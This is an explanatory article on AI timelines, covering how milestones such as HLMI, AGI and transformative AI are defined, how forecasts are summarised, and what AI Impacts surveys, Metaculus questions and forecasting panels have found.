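# AI timelines: forecasting when AI milestones will be reached, and why takeoff speed is a separate question

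## What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. In a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, Ben Pace gives three examples of milestones: developing human-level AI (AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks), beating certain benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks on which developers score their systems), and simulating a mouse-level intelligence. Pace treats takeoff speed, roughly how fast AI advances once it has reached human level, as a closely related but different question. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also lists the two separately.

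People in the field also use "timelines" to mean a person's own opinion about when milestones will be reached. Someone with "short timelines" expects human-level AI, or something near it, within a few years, and someone with "long timelines" expects it to take decades. A date for one milestone is little help in predicting the others. Anyone can check a benchmark score the day a developer publishes it, whereas simulating a mouse brain depends on microscopes and neuroscience as much as on AI.

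### The parts of a usable forecast

Someone who says "AGI by 2035" has not yet made a checkable forecast, because each forecasting body defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) for itself. The speaker also hasn't said how likely they think it is or what they assume about the years in between.

The cure for the vague noun is an operationalisation, a wording precise enough for observers to agree whether the milestone has happened. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) worked one out in a review of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He started from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (Later surveys set the bar higher.) Muehlhauser's version is a machine that can do the following in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau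 of Labor Statistics lists:

- perform at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do the job,
- after six months of training or less,
- at no more than 10,000 times that person's cost.

The date depends on the numbers chosen here, and different readers may want different ones. Muehlhauser suggests that a reader interested in jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human-level cost. A reader worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of a 90th-percentile worker at any price.

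Loose terms still have some use. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud, though once inside they may disagree about when they entered it.

A forecast also needs a probability for each date. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI exists, which gives enough points to sketch a curve. They also told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so each forecast was conditional on that assumption.

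Turning this conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires including the chance of disruption. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2050 if nothing disrupts science, thinks disruption has a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate to 30% if it happened. Her unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%. The conditional forecast also depends on what the respondent counts as disruption. Muehlhauser's list of events that could upset a forecast includes both societal collapse and a reluctance to continue developing AI because of safety concerns. Two respondents who agree about everything else could give different years because only one of them counts a deliberate halt as a disruption.

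### Median, most likely year and interval

The table below gives an invented forecast, dated the start of 2027, for a single milestone. Its only purpose is to show how far apart the usual summary figures can be.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 12% | 12% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 32% |
| 2037–2041 | 14% | 46% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 56% |
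| 2047–2051 | 8% | 64% |
| 2052–2076 | 16% | 80% |
| 2077 or later | 5% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | |

This example assumes that the probability is spread evenly within each period, except that 2034 is the most likely single year, or mode, at 5%. The 10% date then falls early in 2031. The forecaster gives only about a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2034, even though it is the mode. Her median date, by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2043. She has no 90% date because she gives the milestone only an 85% chance of ever arriving. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, so hers begins in 2031 and has no end.

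The 15% for "never" also affects the median. If the forecaster considers only the cases in which the milestone is reached, her median is the date by which her original probabilities add up to 42.5% (half of 85%) instead of 50%, which moves it earlier, to late 2040. Surveys that do not make clear whether "never" is an allowed answer may therefore collect a mix of these two kinds of median.

Time alone also shifts the figures. Suppose the years to 2031 pass without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else. She divides the remaining probabilities by 0.88. The chance for 2032–2036 rises from 20% to about 23%, while the median moves from the end of 2043 to the end of 2046. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may therefore have made no mistake. This is also why some forecasts state explicitly that they assume the milestone has not yet been reached. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative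 priors* explains one such forecast, Tom Davidson's central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 given that nobody had built it yet.

Actual forecasts often have the same lopsided shape. In his essay for Forethought, Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord complains that if Kokotajlo told a policymaker "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five". Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to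 take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

Ord suspects that people disagree about short and long timelines partly because they are describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Some warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and others reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true under Ord's own forecast. So two quoted years are poor evidence of how far two people disagree, although a median of 2030 and a median of 2045 for the same milestone are different beliefs.

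### When machines can do a task and when they do it

Some timelines forecast when machines will be able to do something, and others forecast when they will actually be doing it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, drew this distinction when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but later writers usually omit it when they quote him. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that Simon was describing what would be possible "technologically". "Economically", Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, or face-to-face service. He reasoned from comparative advantage that firms would give machines the tasks in which the machines' lead in productivity was relatively greatest, and people would continue to do the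 rest.

Cost widens the gap between the two dates. Under the operationalisation of HLMI above, a machine that replaced a worker paid $50,000 a year could cost up to $500 million a year and still count, though no employer would have any reason to use it at that price.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three dates. The first is when a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is when firms build it into widely used products and workflows. The third is when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and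 the human team checked it.)

American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both figures and warn against assuming that such historical gaps will hold for AI. But the ChatGPT figure measures how fast people gained access to a product, while the factory figure measures how long they took to reorganise work around a technology. Fast access does not by itself show that reorganisation will be fast, although AI that could help with its own deployment might shorten it.

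### How dates became a research question

Alan Turing (1950) made the best-known early forecast, and it was unusually precise. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ so that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but he didn't say how probable he thought either forecast was.

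Muehlhauser dates Simon's prediction to 1960, while the *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, dates it to 1965. The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to the modern form. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. He made the guess conditional on success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. By 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, give or take ten years.

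The earliest known survey of AI timelines dates from 1972, and the AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The survey does not seem to have asked how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* takes the spread of answers as a sign that researchers had not simply kept predicting "twenty years" ever since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field began. Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey until 2005.

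The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on computer hardware. He estimated how much computation the brain performs, then extended the trend in computing to the year when a machine of that power would become affordable. The *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 1988 prediction of his for 2010. In 2009 he expected a $1,000 computer equivalent to the brain to take another 20 to 30 years. Bostrom (1998) also compared hardware with the brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

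Little of this work built on earlier work. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Katja Grace (2015) described AI Impacts' attempt to collect every existing analysis of when human-level AI would arrive. She called the list short, "though the bar for 'analysis' was low". Muehlhauser's review leaned heavily on work Grace and Paul Christiano published at AI Impacts. He assessed the value of several kinds of evidence about the date, including surveys, hardware trends and the record of past predictions. Grace had also charted all the published individual predictions she knew of, and he found that about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

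Muehlhauser also tried to find out why experts disagreed, and largely failed. Hardly any forecaster had explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify which number was in dispute. In conversation, he sometimes changed a person's mind about one component of a forecast without changing their overall estimate, which made him doubt that the estimate had ever depended on that component. He wondered whether the same was true of his own estimate, a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years.

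### Who uses the dates

Open Philanthropy wanted the review to inform its investigation of the risks from advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues name government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories among the other users. They argue that safety and security measures should be timed to the date at which a capability exists, because a dangerous capability can do harm before its developer releases it widely. Labour and education policy can be timed to the economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. The choice of date matters in practice. In 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

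Individuals use timelines to choose careers and projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from plan to influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which he argues that such a risk is rarely decisive. A project that loses 20% of its expected value because AI may come first keeps 80%, so if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick alternative, it still does eight times as much on average. This calculation depends on the probability that AI arrives before the project has its effect, rather than on the median arrival date.

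Others dispute how much weight the later years deserve. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should plan for short timelines, since work aimed at an early arrival has more leverage when the world has changed less and the danger is greater. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier models, goes further in *Enough about AI timelines*, arguing that most revisions of a forecast change nothing for a person with a strong plan. That is true if the person would follow the plan at any plausible date, but much less so for a doctorate or a new research institute, whose value depends on how many years remain.

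Another reason officials have made little use of forecasts, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that a probability alone does not show what their own choices would change. The researchers recommend conditional questions about how a timeline would move under different investment, strategic or diplomatic policies. For example, a minister considering a limit on computing power for training AI would need two distributions for the same milestone, one with the limit and one without.

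## Which achievement counts as human-level AI

Researchers and forecasters have defined human-level AI in many ways, which differ mainly in what tasks the machine must do, how much it may cost, whether physical work counts, and who judges that it has been achieved.

### Every task and every occupation

The survey definitions are the strictest. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Katja Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had. They asked AI researchers about a point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

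Other respondents instead forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), defined as the point at which someone could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. FAOL therefore cannot come later than HLMI, yet the combined forecasts put it 69 years later. The definitions cannot explain that gap, so at least some respondents must have had something else in mind. They may have added deployment to the definition of FAOL. Sarma and colleagues also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording requires only that the machines could be built.

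Because "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, both milestones depend on robots as well as software. One task that was especially hard to automate would be enough to delay HLMI by decades. Muehlhauser's threshold of 95% of occupations avoids this problem.

The same survey used a looser standard for 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, so a milestone could be reached before anyone had built such a system.

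### Tests that a website can settle

Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, needs milestones that it can eventually declare reached. It has two well-known questions about general AI, and each depends on four tests. The easier one now goes by the name "weakly general AI", but an early version was titled Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system to do all of the following:

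- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that converse by text;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
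- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves part of its text as of March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives an older version in full. The system has to:

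- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose the machine;
- put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic and professional fields, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer to each.

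In both questions the system must be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, or describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs together and calling them one system. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developer can settle either question. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses may also have to vote. The official date is the day the developer first publicly describes the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later.

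Small edits to a question can change what counts as reaching a milestone. The older text on Manifold, a prediction market, requires a 90% average on the question set and at least 75% in every subject, whereas the 2026 text requires only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would meet only the newer condition. Manifold promises to follow Metaculus, so traders who read only Manifold's text may be forecasting a stricter milestone than the one used to settle their bets.

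*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the harder question as both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model-car test could delay the date until long after systems can do remote office work. But none of the four tests involves carrying out a long project or having an original scientific insight, and a system could pass them all while being unable to do most remote jobs. These errors push the date in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

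The forecasting team Samotsvety (2023) used one test instead of four. By its definition, an AGI must pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts on various topics. This is much harder than imitating an ordinary person, and the judges choose the tasks.

### Professional work, research and coding

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run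 as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is much higher than the 90th percentile and has no cost limit. The main text is better to quote because it gives the definition alongside the question the panel answered.

That question concerned the year when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so panelists were forecasting each other's opinions as well as the technology. If they read "every occupation" strictly, that majority could come years after most employers had started treating the system as a competent professional.

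In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, use two milestones of their own. One is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the milestone in Kokotajlo's forecast above, and they also call it "AGI". The other is the automated coder, which arrives earlier in their forecasts. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

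A company can reach the automated coder milestone while its programmers are still useful. Suppose its engineers produce 100 units of work a year without AI, its AI systems produce 110 without engineers, and the two together produce 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone. But firing the engineers would reduce output by 190 units a year, so it will keep them all, and an outside observer who waited for layoffs would miss the date.

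Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is the loosest because it concerns effects. The world economy nearly tripled between about 1760 and 1840, the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. By that measure, someone could argue that ordinary software has already helped cause a comparable transition. A stricter definition requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. This is easier to measure, but it excludes AI that changes who holds power while growth stays ordinary.

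Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a narrower target called PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA would be AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The definition identifies the kind of work that would make AI transformative, but it doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be.

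### One uneven system against nine definitions

| Milestone | Tasks it must do | Cost limit | Physical work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Below human cost | Included | Nobody named |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Below human cost | Included | Nobody named |
| Weakly general AI | Conversation, pronouns, school mathematics, one video game | None | None | Demonstration, developer's statement or vote of three |
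| First general AI system | Conversation, exam questions, programming, model assembly | None | One model car | Demonstration, developer's statement or vote of three |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human cost | Excluded | Majority of the panel |
| Transformative AI | Whatever causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution | None | Not specified | Nobody named |
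| PASTA | All the human work needed to speed up science and technology | None | Included where research needs it | Nobody named |
| Automated coder | Software engineering at an AI company | Implicit in the company's choice | Excluded | The company, by its preference |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Excluded | Nobody named |

An AI system could solve mathematical problems better than any mathematician, converse fluently, do well in written exams and write short programs at an expert level, all for less than a human salary. The same system could still usually fail at projects that would take a skilled person more than a few days, and be unable to control a robot.

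This system is neither HLMI nor FAOL, since it can't do long projects or physical work. Because it can't do long projects, it also doesn't qualify as TED-AI or the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. It might manage 90% of the tasks in some occupations, particularly those with more short tasks than long ones, but the institute requires this in every mainly non-physical occupation. It isn't PASTA either, because research involves long projects and often laboratory work.

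It fails only the car test in Metaculus's harder question. It passes three of the tests in the easier question, and the result depends on how quickly it can learn a 1980s video game, which isn't in the description above. It counts as an automated coder if its speed at small jobs makes up for the large jobs it would leave unfinished without the engineers. It could even be transformative if its mathematics led to enough new technology, though nobody could tell by testing the system alone.

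Suppose its developer fixes one weakness. If the system learns to complete projects lasting months or years as well as top experts do, it could meet the definitions of TED-AI, the automated coder and the institute's AGI but still be unable to assemble the Ferrari. If it learns to control a robot instead, it could become Metaculus's "first general AI system" without being able to do an office job. The order of the milestones therefore depends on which weakness developers overcome first, and a forecaster can't get the date of one milestone by adding a fixed number of years to the date of another.

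### Scores instead of a threshold

Some researchers have replaced the single threshold with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately for performance and generality. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed the chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, as emerging AGI. On this scale, the imagined system would be superhuman at the narrow task of mathematics but rank much lower for general ability. This describes the system better than a yes or no, but someone must still decide which cognitive tasks count towards "competent AGI" and how many of them make up "most".

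Hendrycks and colleagues attempted a number in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and took a list of abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
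- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 (2023) an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

Since no ability can count for more than 10%, superhuman mathematics adds no more to the total than the mathematics of a well-educated adult. Exceptional skill in one area therefore can't offset a weakness in another. But a system that can't form lasting memories could still score 90%, even though it would be useless for any job that takes months to learn. The total is also a poor basis for extrapolation. A rise of 30 points between two models doesn't mean that the next 30 will take as long, because the missing points may be for abilities that the usual training methods don't improve.

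### Whether AGI has already arrived

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Marcus was right about the definition, and nobody can check Huang's claim without one. But *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, agrees with Huang's conclusion and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped develop the percentage score described above, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Marcus can bet on a harder milestone, but a system that failed it might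 still be AGI under the definition he helped write, so he would need to say which of the two he thinks has not been reached.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on a benchmark of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, recruited roughly 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving experience or ability. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels when it ran inside software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

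That is consistent, because the baseline represents a typical successful member of the public, not a 90th-percentile lawyer or engineer, and the puzzles don't test whether a system can run a project for a month. The result does bear on one factual question, how efficiently Astra learns unfamiliar rules. A sceptic who predicted that people would learn them more efficiently would have to concede that point.

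An earlier argument concerned Metaculus's easier question. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), a second-hand account on a news aggregator, reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick cited a claim by Stefan Schubert that AI had met most of the conditions. The post credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Even if all three results are correct, they come from three different models, and Metaculus requires a single system to meet every condition. A later model may well be able to do all three, but someone has to test it under the stated conditions, including the limit on SAT papers in its training data.

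One way to separate disputes over words from disputes over facts is to have both sides adopt the same definition and see whether they still disagree. If AGI means HLMI, Astra does not qualify as long as people remain better or cheaper at even one job, such as plumbing, and Huang's supporters would probably accept that. If it means the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, the dispute is a factual one about whether Astra outperforms 90th-percentile accountants, lawyers and managers on nine-tenths of their non-physical tasks at an acceptable cost. Results from a puzzle benchmark cannot show that. Even shared definitions would not end every argument. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

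### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think better definitions would not solve the problem. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because it was obvious when it had exploded and it changed the world at once. They argue that neither will be true of AGI.

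Their case against observability starts with the two ways of defining AGI. The first is by what a system can do, which researchers can test in advance. But a system's economic effects also depend on the firms, laws and people around it, so no particular level of ability has special significance. The second is by those economic effects. They matter, but they may take decades to appear, so historians would be dating AGI long after the system's release.

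Narayanan and Kapoor also expect no sudden impact, because companies, customers and industries adapt to new technology at human speed. A country that builds AGI first may gain less than one that uses it more widely. They apply the same reasoning to danger, distinguishing a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. That power depends largely on the access and authority people give the system. A government would therefore learn little about what to do right away from an announcement that AGI exists.

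This is a strong argument against planning around one date for an undefined AGI. It is weaker against forecasting in general, because a forecaster can replace AGI with a precisely defined event. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such events that should make planners reconsider their assumptions: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event matters if it gives a government or company a reason to act differently, even if it doesn't transform the economy immediately. Automating AI research would also matter before the wider economy adopted the technology, because the AI companies themselves would be the users.

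The substitute must also measure something that matters, which precision does not guarantee. Exploring 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* is easy to verify, but few decisions depend on it. The automated coder matters far more, but whether it has been reached depends on a choice that no company is likely to face in public. It is also difficult to measure from outside whether AI has automated more than half of AI research, so Sarma and colleagues want the leading laboratories to track the automated share of their research in formats that they could share. Otherwise, outsiders would have to infer that proportion from indirect signs, and could disagree about whether the milestone had passed even when using the same definition.

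## Surveys and forecasting panels on human-level AI

AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public have given dates for human-level AI that differ by decades. AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys. In its latest round, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2042, while those asked about full automation of labour (FAOL) gave it an even chance only by 2098. A standing panel of experts puts AGI at around 2050, and forecasters on Metaculus expect their "first general AI system" in 2032. The dates differ partly because some of the groups are forecasting different milestones, but they also depend on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

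### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. All had published in the previous year at one of five major conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2022 round drew on only two of the conferences.

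The organisers randomly assign each respondent to one of two question formats. Half estimate how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Either format produces three points on a curve that shows how the respondent's probability rises over time. AI Impacts fills in the rest with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can't always match all three points. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after only about 35 years, so the fitted curve can only approximate the three answers. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may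 never come.

AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 25%, the average is 50%. That makes 2047 the group's median date, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

Averaging years would be worse than averaging probabilities because a few very late answers can raise the mean by decades. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, reposted in 2025 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, let respondents choose any year up to 5000. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081. When AI Impacts averages probabilities for 2050, someone who expects HLMI in 5000 affects the average no more than someone who expects it in 2300.

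Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers, trying other choices at each step. Using flexible curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points made little difference to the group result. He also took the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. On this analysis, the median expert gave the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts had reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 from the same survey.

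Both results describe the 2023 survey correctly. Adamczewski's also shows how widely the respondents disagreed, with the middle half of them giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. His code is public, so readers who prefer other choices can apply them to the same data.

### Four rounds of dates

The table shows when each round's combined forecast reaches 50%. The first column gives the year AI Impacts collected the answers.

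| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then changed it by a year after cleaning the data and correcting its code. Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December of that year, but AI Impacts didn't publish its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. The dates for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

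Portfolio describes the wait for HLMI as having shrunk from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the time between the first round and the last, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Similarly, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) called the timeline about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had already passed, so the forecast date had hardly moved.

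Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. Researchers revised their forecasts for narrower tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, the difference suggests that many had changed their general impression of where AI was heading more than their view of any particular obstacle.

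Each round draws a new sample, so it is hard to tell whether individuals changed their minds. Grace and colleagues found no sign that adding four venues in 2023 notably affected the opinions reported. The best evidence on individuals comes from an earlier, quieter period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for HLMI seemed to move from 2062 to 2076, but the changes within individuals were not statistically significant.

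The gap between question formats is larger than the fall in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 round, respondents asked for a number of years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. A researcher who writes "20 years" next to 50% might well answer 30% when asked for the chance within 20 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The difference between formats can't explain the fall, though, since the organisers used both in each round. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

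### Why HLMI and FAOL are decades apart

Although FAOL logically cannot come after HLMI, respondents have put it at least half a century later in every round.

AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, and in 2023 it had 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. With groups of that size, chance differences in how optimistic the respondents were could not produce a gap of 69 years.

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that no major disruption holds back science, so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or a halt to AI development. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. For FAOL, the forecast was only 10% by 2037. If the two questions describe the same event, disruption could explain this gap only if respondents believed it would remove two-thirds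 of the event's probability within 14 years. Few people who believed that would be likely to give FAOL an even chance at any later date.

Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The other answers in the survey give this little support. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, seven years before the combined date for HLMI. Respondents to the FAOL questions were also asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often named computing and mathematical work, followed by the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts. Most of those jobs are not manual, though AI researchers may have been inclined to name their own.

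That request may have pushed the dates later. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an especially hard case. Someone who had just named "mathematician" would probably give the date when they expected machines to replace mathematicians. Respondents to the HLMI question weren't asked to think of the hardest task, although the definition includes it, so some of them may have given dates for AI that can do most tasks.

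Respondents may also have made the same mistake as Sarma and colleagues and treated FAOL as requiring deployment.

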